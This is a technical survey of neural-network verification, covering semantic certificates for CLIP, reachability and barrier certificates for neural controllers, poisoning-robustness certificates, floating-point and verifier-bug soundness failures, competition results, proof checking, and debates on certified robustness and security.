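Vision-language models such as CLIP turn both images and sentences into vectors of length 1, called embeddings. To classify an image, the model compares the image's embedding with those of sentences such as "a photo of a gyoza" and picks the class whose sentence gives the largest inner product. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of sentences to define a change, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The method needs no training images of the change.

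The two sentence embeddings span a plane. The method splits the image's embedding into a part inside this plane, of length r, and a remainder z⊥ at right angles to it. It then rotates the first part towards the second sentence and leaves the remainder alone:

γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥,

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane. Since every class score is an inner product, the difference between any two scores has the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C, with constants that are easy to calculate.

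Basic trigonometry is therefore enough to find where the answer changes. If the difference is 0.06 cos φ − 0.08 sin φ + 0.05, it starts at 0.11 for φ = 0 and first reaches zero at about 67°. Repeating this for all pairs of classes gives every angle at which the answer could change, and so a complete list of the ranges in which it stays the same. In one example, a photograph of gyoza kept its label for the first 77% of the way towards "triangular", after which the label changed to samosa.

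The result is exact and needs no sampling, but it applies only to vectors on a single arc. The proof doesn't cover the part of the model that turns pixels into embeddings, so it doesn't show that a photograph of a more triangular gyoza would have an embedding on that arc.

Yang and colleagues allow for some mismatch. If the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than δ times the distance between the two class embeddings, every embedding within δ of the arc point gets the same label. The user has to choose δ because estimating the real mismatch would require further annotation. Image and sentence embeddings often lie far apart even when they match, and if δ is large enough to allow for this, few cases may be certifiable.

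To check whether the arcs resemble visible changes, Yang and colleagues compared them with sequences of images. They fitted a second arc to the embeddings of each sequence and measured how much the two arcs differed in the share over which the label stayed the same. For generated pictures of pets changing colour, the average difference was 6.9 percentage points, compared with 12.6 points for a baseline that draws a straight line between two images. For real photographs of cars in different colours, the difference was 11.3 points for the arcs and 32.8 points for the baseline.

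The method was less accurate on real photographs of aircraft from different viewpoints, with an average difference of 26.8 points. For aircraft on different backgrounds, it did slightly worse than the baseline, at 14.9 points compared with 13.0. The comparison with real photographs is also partly circular, because the same model ordered the photographs. Some of the best results are differences of zero, but Yang and colleagues caution that these can occur when the label never changes along the image sequence, which gives little information about where a change would occur.

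### From generated images to real ones

A classifier could be certified on every image a generator can produce and still misclassify a real slanted digit outside that set. This gap is worth taking seriously because *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that training methods that worked against synthetic changes gave little or no consistent improvement on real ones.

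One response is to prove that the generator can approximate the real change. Wu and colleagues rely on a 2020 result by Wong and Kolter for conditional variational autoencoders. If the generator's loss over the whole population is low enough, then with high probability every real pair (x, x̃) has a code of size at most α from which the generator produces an image within distance β of the real image x̃. Both α and β depend on the loss.

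Even then, a certificate for generated images applies to real ones only if the certified δ is at least α and the classifier tolerates the remaining error β. A verifier could account for β by adding a small ball of pixel noise to the generator's output, but this would make the proof harder. The condition on δ is already demanding. If the code were a single number, δ would have to be about 2 to cover 95% of random draws, more than ten times the average radius certified for shear. Wu and colleagues also concede that the theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice.

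An engineer could also measure coverage by setting aside real pairs that the generator has never seen, searching for the code that best reproduces each changed image, and recording the size of the code and the remaining error. If all of 1,000 such pairs fell within the certified limits, the share of uncovered changes would be below 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided that future images come from the same source. Wu and colleagues offer a weaker check by showing sample images from their generators. Yang and colleagues come closer to testing coverage with their image sequences, but they compare how often labels change, not how well the arc reproduces each image.

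The third response is for people to look at the counterexamples. When a proof over a generator fails, the verifier can produce a specific image as a counterexample. The classifier is at fault if the digit is still readable, and the generator is at fault if it has turned a 3 into something else. In the latter case, Wu and colleagues suggest collecting more training data for that kind of input. They compare this to industrial verification, in which engineers keep revising a specification with the product team.

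Inspecting counterexamples reveals when a generator distorts the image, but not when its changes are too mild. If a generator draws only light fog, the proof succeeds and leaves no counterexample to inspect. Finding that fault requires real photographs of heavy fog.

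## Certificates for networks inside dynamical systems

The certificates so far mostly cover one output for one input. In a control loop, each command affects the next input, so a proof of safety has to cover the network and the plant together. Proving that the network is robust is not enough. For example, a controller that outputs 0 for every input is perfectly robust, because changing the input never changes its output. But if the plant multiplies the distance from the target by 1.2 at every step, an offset of 0.1 grows to 3.8 in 20 steps under this controller.

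### Reachable sets, invariant sets and certificate functions

The reachable set at a given step contains every state the system can be in at that step, for all the starting states and disturbances the model allows. Verifiers usually compute a larger set guaranteed to contain it. If none of these larger sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last step computed, though perhaps not afterwards.

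An invariant set is a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside. If the set contains no unsafe states, a system that starts in it stays safe forever.

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases with every step of the system. Under some technical conditions, the existence of such a function proves that the system settles at the target. If disturbances never stop, V can only be required to decrease until the state is near the target, which proves that the state stays near the target but not that it settles there.

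A barrier certificate B is at most 0 on all starting states and positive on all unsafe ones. If B is at most 0 at one step, it must also be at most 0 at the next, under every allowed disturbance. The system then never reaches an unsafe state. Unlike a Lyapunov function, a barrier certificate does not show that the system converges to a goal state, so even a system that never moves can have one.

### A loop with one state variable

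Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and let x⁺ be its value one step later:

x⁺ = ax + u + w.

The engineer knows only that a lies between 1.1 and 1.3 and that the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in size. The controller's command is u = −0.8x, which a network with two ReLUs can compute exactly. Substituting it gives

x⁺ = (a − 0.8)x + w.

The factor a − 0.8, called the closed-loop gain, is between 0.3 and 0.5, so |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.1. If |x| is at most 0.2, the right-hand side is at most 0.2, so the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is invariant.

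The other three proofs use the same inequality. From any starting state with |x| ≤ 1, the reachable states lie within 0.6 of the centre after one step, 0.4 after two and 0.3 after three. The function V = |x| falls at every step until |x| is at most 0.2. If the unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 1.5, then B = |x| − 1 is a barrier certificate for these starting states.

A verifier that bounds ax and u separately ignores the cancellation between them, so it cannot prove any of this. For |x| ≤ 0.2, ax lies within ±0.26 and u within ±0.16, so with the disturbance x⁺ lies within ±0.52. Each step multiplies the bound by 2.1 and adds 0.1, so after ten steps it is about 485.

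Linear bounds preserve the cancellation. For |x| ≤ 0.2, the verifier writes ax as 1.2x plus an error of at most 0.1|x| ≤ 0.02, so x⁺ is 0.4x plus that error and a disturbance of at most 0.1. The total is at most 0.2, and this bound is exact.

If the true value of a is 1.9, outside the assumed range, the gain is 1.1 and the loop is unstable. Even without disturbances, an offset of 0.1 grows past 1 in 25 steps. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to plants whose value of a lies in the assumed range.

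### Training with the verifier in the loop

A controller can work well and still be hard to verify, just as a classifier can. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) therefore computes reachable sets during training. At each training step, CROWN computes a box around the states reachable after one time step, and that box becomes the starting set for the next. The loss penalises boxes that are large, overlap an obstacle or lie far from the goal. Gradients pass back through all the boxes to the controller's weights.

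Their first plant is a unicycle model whose state is two position coordinates and a heading. It had to drive around two obstacles from a starting state known to within 0.1 in each variable. A controller with three hidden layers reached the goal in 24 steps, and none of its boxes touched an obstacle. A simpler linear controller also avoided the obstacles in sampled runs, but one of its boxes overlapped an obstacle, so the proof failed.

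A second plant, a simplified quadrotor with six state variables, avoided two obstacles over 20 steps of 0.4 seconds each. Both models leave out disturbances during the run, so the proofs cover only uncertainty about the starting state.

Another unicycle experiment added a penalty on changes between successive boxes. The box at step 23 then lay inside the box at step 22, which makes the earlier box an invariant set that the vehicle can never leave. That box is about 5.5 units long and the goal region is only 1 unit across, so the proof does not show that the vehicle stays at the goal.

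Training took 44.5 seconds on a standard test problem, the Van der Pol oscillator, compared with 187.6 seconds for an earlier method that estimated gradients numerically. Penalizing box size also appears to do little harm to control performance. A unicycle controller trained with a strong penalty behaved almost identically to one trained with a weak penalty, but had much tighter boxes. Chaudhury and colleagues present individual controllers and give no success rate over repeated training runs. They note that penalties do not guarantee a safe controller, so the final one still has to pass verification.

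### Larger systems and longer horizons

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) extends this approach to plants that move continuously between commands. It represents a set of states as a Taylor model, here a mostly linear function of shared unknowns plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. CROWN bounds the controller's command in the same form. The verifier then holds the command fixed and follows the plant's differential equation until the next command.

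Earlier tools often reduced the Taylor model to plain intervals before passing it to the network verifier. This discards the link between state and command, as in the lane example. Keeping the linear terms avoids much of the loss, and a GPU can process many starting sets at once.

The largest test was a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables in total. Computing the reachable sets for 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, took 0.20 seconds. The computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position coordinates as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs. Sampling underestimates the true sets, so the computed sets probably exceed them by less than this ratio suggests.

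The looseness of the bounds depends on the plant as well as its size. For a ten-joint arm with 40 state variables, the computed range of hand positions was 1.8 to 2.0 times as wide as the sampled range. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the ratio to between 1.4 and 1.5 but increased the running time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

Reachable sets are harder to bound over long horizons. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon for a single quadrotor up to five times, the computed reachable set became infinite for 42% of test trajectories. An infinite set contains the true one but can't be used to certify safety. Splitting on the three orientation angles lowered the share of trajectories with infinite sets to 24%.

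They also trained controllers and models of the plant with a penalty on the size of the reachable sets. This made the sets much tighter, and they describe the degradation in tracking and prediction as slight. A planner then used the trained networks to fly a quadrotor around an obstacle and to push a T-shaped block past a forbidden region. It repeatedly sampled action sequences, computed the reachable sets for each, and penalised sets that were unsafe or too large.

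With small disturbances or none, this planner succeeded about as often as an ordinary planner with ordinary networks. With large disturbances it succeeded much more often, especially on the quadrotor. Because safety enters the planner's score only as a penalty, a high success rate does not mean that every chosen plan was proven safe.

### Errors in the estimated state

A controller that relies on a camera acts on an estimate of the state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, verify such controllers against the worst estimation errors. They work backwards from failure to find the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which some allowed sequence of errors and disturbances leads to failure within a set time. Every state outside the tube is safe for that time.

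The calculation places a grid over the state space. At the end of the horizon, the value of each grid point is its distance from the failure region, which is negative inside the region. The solver then works backward in small time steps. At each step, it gives every point the smaller of two numbers: its distance from failure and the lowest value that any error can lead to one step later. Points with a positive value when the solver reaches the start of the horizon are safe. In continuous time, this rule becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

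A formula gives the worst error at each point for a simple controller, while for a network, α,β-CROWN bounds the commands it could give for any estimate close enough to the true state. The solver then treats every command within those bounds as possible, which may enlarge the tube but cannot make the solver miss a failure.

In the first case, a network estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from camera images, and a simple formula steers the aircraft, which moves at 5 metres per second. Failure means moving 10 metres or more from the centreline within 20 seconds. The calculation took at most two seconds on a GPU. The starting state was provably safe for error bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the network's errors on test images.

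At 99.7% coverage, the original steering settings were no longer safe, but others were safe. Settings that responded too strongly to the estimated position made the aircraft overcorrect and leave the runway. Settings that responded too strongly to the estimated heading let the aircraft drift while it appeared aligned.

The 99.68% is a share of test images, not the probability that the aircraft stays on the runway. If camera frames resemble the test images, at least one frame in about 300 will have an error outside the bound. The proof no longer applies after one such frame, but the frame may not cause a failure, because the proof assumes the worst errors throughout the 20 seconds. The test images also came from a flight simulator, so the bound may be too small for a real camera.

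The second case is a rover whose position estimate gets worse in the dark until it turns on its headlights. Lin and colleagues compared an expert controller with a network trained to imitate it. The network's tube was larger, partly because the network imitates the expert imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its commands are loose. To guarantee safety, the rover had to turn on its lights slightly earlier with the network, which used some extra energy. For the expert controller, the backward calculation found many unsafe states that 10,000 random runs from each grid point missed.

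Bounding the network's commands took about 30 minutes on a grid with 100 points for each of three state variables and time. With six state variables and time, the same resolution would need 100 trillion points. Lin and colleagues get tight results for small systems, but their method in this form cannot handle the 72 variables of the quadrotor swarm.

On a simpler rover problem, they compared the method with NNV 2.0, a verifier that propagates sets instead of using a grid. NNV's tube had 1.9 times the volume of theirs at a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times at 2.5 seconds. The grid solution has numerical error because the solver estimates slopes from neighbouring points.

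### Certificates that are themselves networks

A Lyapunov function or barrier certificate is hard to write by hand for a complicated plant. *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) credits Prajna (2006) with introducing barrier certificates, and warns that the convex optimisation used to find them can give unsound results through numerical error. A network can represent the certificate instead. Training fits the network only at sampled states, so a verifier must then check the certificate's conditions everywhere. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the training algorithm adds it to the data and retrains the network.

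*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* removes this alternation. Its loss uses sound bounds on all the barrier conditions over sets of states, so a loss of zero proves that these conditions hold.

Two benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition test certificates of this kind. Ladner and colleagues describe LSNC-ReLU, which concerns a neural controller for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The standard model of such a quadrotor has six state variables, three for position and tilt and three for their rates of change. The verifier has to prove the Lyapunov conditions on randomly chosen rings c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Each proof covers only the states in its ring, so proving stability requires enough rings to cover the whole region.

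The designers replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that most tools could handle the problem. A successful proof therefore applies to the approximation, and extends to the original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

The other benchmark, cersyve, contains nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task comes with two certificates, one from after initial training and one from after fine-tuning. Cersyve combines the certificate, the controller and the plant into a single network that an ordinary verifier can check. The verifier must prove, over the entire bounded state space, that the region the certificate marks as safe contains no forbidden state and that the system cannot leave that region. These systems are much smaller than the quadrotor swarm, but their certificates must hold at every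 state and for all time, whereas a reachable set follows one set of starting states for a limited time.

### Training as a dynamical system

Gradient training is also a loop, because each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam et al., 2025) uses this to study data poisoning, with the weights θ as the state and the batches of data as the input. An adversary may change an unknown share of the training images, each by at most δ in a stated norm. Weights are unsafe if their test accuracy is more than α below that of cleanly trained weights.

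The exact certificate is a function B of the weights with three properties:

- B(θ) ≤ 0 for all possible starting weights.
- B(θ) > 0 for all unsafe weights.
- If B(θ) ≤ 0, then B is also at most 0 after the next update, for every allowed poisoning.

If all three hold, the final weights are safe under every allowed attack. However, the first two conflict if the standard for unsafe weights stays fixed. An untrained network guesses at random, so its accuracy is far below the final clean accuracy, and B would have to be positive at the starting weights. Taheri and colleagues compare the starting weights with an equally untrained clean network. The standard then changes during training, but B depends only on the weights.

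A follow-up, *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by Taheri and Zamani, lets B depend on time as well and allows for randomness in training. B must be at least 1 on unsafe weights at the final step, and its expected value must never rise from one step to the next. If B is never negative and starts at 0.05 or less, the probability of ending with unsafe weights is at most 5%.

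Checking such conditions exactly is infeasible because they cover infinitely many weights and attacks. In the 2025 paper, Taheri and colleagues train a network to represent B on samples from 2,000 to 4,000 poisoned training runs, then check its conditions on 600 to 1,800 fresh runs. If no failures occur in the fresh runs, this limits the failure rate ε for further runs from the same source, much as a unanimous vote does in randomized smoothing. With 1,800 fresh runs and 99.99% confidence, ε is at most about 0.5%.

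On CIFAR-10, an attacker could move a fifth of the training images by up to 0.52 in Euclidean distance. Test accuracy was certified to stay at 70% or more under this attack, with ε = 1.5%. The certificate required at least 2,600 training runs.

This probability applies only to attacks from the same source as the samples, which came from three known methods. The guarantee therefore does not extend to a new kind of attack, although the exact conditions would. The samples also contain weights only from the start and end of training, so they do not test the update condition in between. Checking that the fresh poisoned runs all end with acceptable accuracy could give the same percentage without a barrier.

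*FullCert* (2024) gives a deterministic guarantee instead. Throughout training, it maintains interval bounds that contain every network the allowed poisonings could produce. The proof doesn't use sampled attacks, but Taheri and colleagues note that such bounds tend to loosen as training progresses. The lane example shows how quickly they can loosen when each update starts from the previous interval.

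### Error in the plant model

All the proofs about physical systems depend on a bound on the difference between the model and the real plant. Some of that difference comes from simplifying known equations, and calculus can bound that part. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) replaces the plant near a planned path with a linear model. It bounds the resulting error using the largest second derivatives and adds that error to the disturbance set. For example, this method shows that replacing sin x with x for |x| ≤ 0.2 causes an error of at most 0.004.

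Xu and colleagues' backward reachable sets guarantee that at each step some command keeps the state on a safe route to the target, but the trained network may not choose that command. They therefore give only a statistical guarantee for the network, which they test on a simulated car. The calculation also assumes a known limit on outside disturbances and correct equations for the car.

When the equations are unknown, the bound has to come from data. Shen and Chou give guarantees for their learned models and suggest adding an error bound from conformal prediction, which measures the model's error on held-out data and takes a high quantile. With 999 held-out errors, the 990th smallest bounds the next error with a probability of at least 99%, if the next error comes from the same distribution.

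An error bound that is likely to hold at any one step may still fail during a long run. If each of 100 independent errors has a 99% chance of staying within the bound, all 100 stay within it only 37% of the time. An engineer can instead record the largest error in each of many complete runs and use a quantile of these maxima as the bound. The runs must use the controller that will be deployed, because a different controller may take the plant to states where the model is less accurate.

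*Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient* (2021) also treats the plant as unknown. It learns a Lyapunov function V from observed trajectories and requires V to decrease along disturbed versions of them too. The evidence that this condition holds on new trajectories is again statistical.

If measurements show that the plant has changed, the old certificate may be repairable. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) starts with a barrier certificate that is valid in the original environment and adjusts it to the new one. In the lane example, if a rises to 1.5, the interval of ±0.2 is no longer invariant, but an interval of ±0.34 is. At a = 1.9, no bounded interval is invariant, so the engineer has to change the controller rather than repair the certificate.

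Of the controller studies described here, only Shen and Chou's includes a hardware test. A Kuka robot arm pushed the T-shaped block to its goal while the planner updated its plan about ten times a second, or five times with an extra refinement step. This shows the calculation is fast enough for a real robot. But they describe the test as qualitative, and it provides no measured bound on the difference between the learned model and the real block.

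## Tests of the verifiers and limits of their guarantees

A correct proof about a controller can fail in use because the plant model is wrong. A proof about any network can also fail because the computer running the network rounds its numbers, or because the verifier may contain bugs. Researchers have found false certificates caused by rounding and by verifier bugs.

### Exact proofs and rounded networks

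Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. Adding the same terms in a different order, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, gives 1. The order in which a computer adds the terms of a weighted sum can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images it processes at once.

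Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, efficiently found inputs that refute the robustness claims of a complete verifier. A complete verifier can certify an input up to the decision boundary, which leaves no margin for rounding error. A looser certificate usually understates the safe radius, and that margin might absorb the error.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier that uses a Lipschitz constant L and certifies an input at radius ε when the gap between the top two scores exceeds Lε. The certifier computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, but Murray still found false certificates on three ordinary networks. They occurred only at Euclidean radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the standard radii for these networks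 are 0.141 to 0.3. At the standard radii, a search among images with ordinary 8-bit pixels did not refute any test image's certificate.

Murray then altered the weights so that each network computed almost the same function in exact arithmetic, but its rounding errors were about a million times larger. The altered digit network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. On CIFAR-10, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

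The remedy is to bound the rounding error separately. If the computed gap is off by at most E throughout the ball, the certificate holds when the gap at x exceeds Lε + 2E, which allows for one error at x and another at the changed input. In the earlier example with a gap of 2 and L = 1, an error of one millionth reduces the certified radius from 2 to 1.999998, and an error of 1 reduces it to zero. Murray's certifier uses a bound of this kind and rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It takes milliseconds per input and loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements in 64-bit arithmetic recover most of the loss. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

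Rounding is harder to bound when the order of operations is unknown. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on the computer that runs them. One was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration missed both the change triggered by precision and the hardest change triggered by the order of additions. The order-triggered change, however, did not appear in any of the eight computing environments they tried.

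Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still analyse a different function from the one the deployed network computes. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are valid if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed network, but they know of no sound method for systems in which the order varies unpredictably. The failures at ordinary radii all involve networks designed to deceive, so they matter most to users who verify networks from untrusted suppliers.

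### Planted counterexamples and known answers

Finding bugs in a verifier requires problems with known answers. Verifiers usually run an attack before attempting a proof, so a counterexample that the attack finds never tests the proof stage. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 26 small networks to have counterexamples that attacks would miss.

For each network, ten random inputs were drawn and a counterexample was planted at a random point near the edge of each input's uncertainty set. One part of the training loss pushes the network towards a wrong answer at that point, but only by a small margin, because an attack would find a confident error more easily. The other part is adversarial training, which removes errors that PGD finds elsewhere in the set. A counterexample was kept only if it escaped both AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of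 5,000 steps, and 206 did. In two networks examined closely, the planted points lay on average only 0.0003 and 0.0007 from the decision boundary, although the radii of the sets were 0.5 and 0.2.

Any proof of robustness for one of these 206 cases is false. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each produced ten false proofs in one of their two modes, and fewer in the other. The 2023 version of Marabou produced 29. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors of the first two tools to a library that both use to compute bounds. For average pooling, a layer that replaces each window of pixels with its mean, the library assumed that the windows lie exactly side by side and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did not. Its developers have fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in its interaction with an external optimiser, but the cause is unknown.

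The shared bug weakens the common practice of checking verifiers by comparing their answers, because two tools that use the same library can agree on a false proof. Passing the benchmark is also limited evidence of soundness, since a tool can avoid errors by not answering. PyRAT, for example, gave no false proofs, but it left all the planted cases it supports undecided.

The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of networks built from logic puzzles, 50 with a solution and 50 without. A solution to the puzzle gives a counterexample to the property being verified, so the designer knows in advance which properties are true and which are false. However, the networks have only one hidden layer, and the benchmark would miss a bug in average pooling.

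The 2026 competition included both kinds of test. Its version of SoundnessBench had 60 instances on networks with standard layers. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found 45 counterexamples, proved 14 properties and received one penalty for a wrong verdict. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. On SAT ReLU, CORA received one penalty, the deliberately basic SuperSimple received 14, and Agate, an early prototype, received 42.

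### Wrong verdicts and the tolerance rule

The next table gives all the wrong verdicts the organisers counted in the regular tracks of the last two competitions. A dash means the tool did not compete.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
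| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Vibecheck, Bright and n2v, all new in 2026, had no penalties. The penalty counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate received no credit for any counterexample all year, which suggests that many of its 955 penalties were for missing or invalid counterexamples. Penalties can also outweigh many correct answers. On the sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct verdicts and 86 wrong ones, resulting in −3,270 points and a score of zero.

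The two columns for 2025 come from the same runs, scored in two ways. Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, a counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another, so they checked for violations once exactly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The tolerance raised the total number of wrong verdicts from 62 to 495, because accepting more counterexamples also means rejecting more proofs.

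A tolerance can change the problem being verified. Suppose a network returns its input x, which must lie between 0 and 1, and the property to verify is that the output never exceeds 1. This property is true, but if the rules let x exceed its limit by up to 10⁻⁶, then x = 1.0000005 counts as a counterexample. One tool could prove the original property while another refuted the version with the tolerance, and both results would be correct.

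The 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample's input to satisfy the original constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed software versions and check the output. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers cannot use the counterexample to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference run is a floating-point calculation, so it may disagree with exact arithmetic in very close cases.

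α,β-CROWN's error rate of one wrong verdict in 3,165 is low, but the organisers can only count errors that someone exposes. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark, but the results later turned out to be unsound. ACT's 200 vision-transformer proofs from 2026 are hard to judge because the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, according to its designers.

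### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but checking a claim that none exists is harder. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that verifying a whole verifier is usually intractable, because such programs are large and optimised for speed. A verifier can instead output a proof for a small, separate program to check, so that users have to trust only the checker.

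The earlier function f(x) = (x + 2) − ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1, gives an example of such a proof. A counterexample would need f(x) ≤ 0, and the proof rules this out by splitting the range at x = 0. On the left, the ReLU is 0, so a counterexample would satisfy both x + 2 ≤ 0 and −x − 1 ≤ 0. Adding these gives 1 ≤ 0, which is impossible. On the right, f(x) is always 2, so a counterexample would require 2 ≤ 0. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole range and that each sum is correct, regardless of how the verifier chose the split.

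In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues modified Marabou to produce proofs by recording the steps of its search. This increased the running time on ACAS Xu properties by 5.7% on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it. The original checker was part of Marabou. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a separate one written in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. Users can make this checker faster by giving up verified data structures or by accepting some parts of a proof unchecked.

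Proof size is a problem because a long search produces a long proof. The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens proofs by 37% to 82% on average and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%. Verifiers that first simplify the network must also prove that the simplification is valid. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents work in progress on this. *TorchLean* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to define the network, compute its bounds and check certificates, so that all three refer to the same mathematical object.

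The competition does not yet require proofs of this kind, though its organisers name them as a long-term goal. Proof checking would catch errors such as the average-pooling bug, provided the checker did not share the faulty code. It would not catch a mismatch between exact and rounded arithmetic. Murray's false certificates, for example, came from a formally verified program that correctly analysed the network in exact arithmetic.

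### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure, and that it may harm security by encouraging false confidence. The natural defence is that certificates have always applied only to the stated norm and radius.

An input that has already been attacked can also receive a certificate. A deployed system has no correct labels to compare with, so a certificate shows only that the system's answer stays the same under small changes to the input. A classifier that always gives the same answer would be certified on every input, including those it gets wrong.

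The conditional defence answers part of this. Suppose the system receives an image with a certified radius of 0.5, and the attacker could have moved it by at most 0.3. The original image then lies inside the certified ball, so the network would have given it the same answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant when the attacker's limit is known. An attacker with no such limit can move an image deep into the wrong class, where it may receive a large certificate. The certificate is therefore useful only if something outside the network limits the attacker.

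An attacker may use a different norm from the one in the certificate, or may rotate the image. This is not a flaw in the theorem, because a user can work out what the certificate covers in another norm. But even a correct conversion doesn't protect against changes outside that coverage.

Certified radii are often so small that people would not notice a change just beyond them. The conditional defence is weakest here, because an attacker can succeed with an invisible change even when the guarantee is true. This objection is about current performance, and larger certified radii would answer it.

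Cullen and colleagues add that publishing a radius helps an attacker by showing where not to search. Knowing the radius can't break the certificate, and an attacker with full access to the network could often compute it anyway. Publishing it could still save effort for an attacker willing to change the input by more than the radius, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

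Their last argument is that words such as "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protection, turning certification into what they call security theatre. They argue that this complacency could cancel the benefit of a partial improvement. This is plausible, but they rely on experience with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data, and do not measure how users interpret robustness certificates. Stating the norm, the radius and the assumed attacker beside every certificate would address much of the concern.

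### Aviation and language models

Aviation regulators have begun to examine formal methods for neural networks. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, published a technical report on using these methods. Collins also supplies the competition's benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts. According to the benchmark's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, certification authorities will approve safety-critical functions only if they are designed and verified with high-assurance methods.

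The benchmark checks that small sensor changes have little effect on the prediction, that the prediction moves in the right direction as readings change, and that it stays in an expected range for given inputs. In 2026, seven tools decided all 62 instances, proving 45 and refuting 17. Collins presents the networks as a realistic case for future avionics, not as an approved product. The joint report and the benchmark show that a regulator and a manufacturer are interested, but not that any authority has accepted such a proof or that a product in service relies on one. Cullen and colleagues describe certification research as still at a low technology readiness level.

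For large language models, the competition's proofs cover only a small classifier placed after the model. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons sorts the result, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box that contained the resulting numbers. The best tools proved that the classifier gives the right answer throughout 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs do not cover rewordings that fall outside the boxes or anything a chatbot writes.
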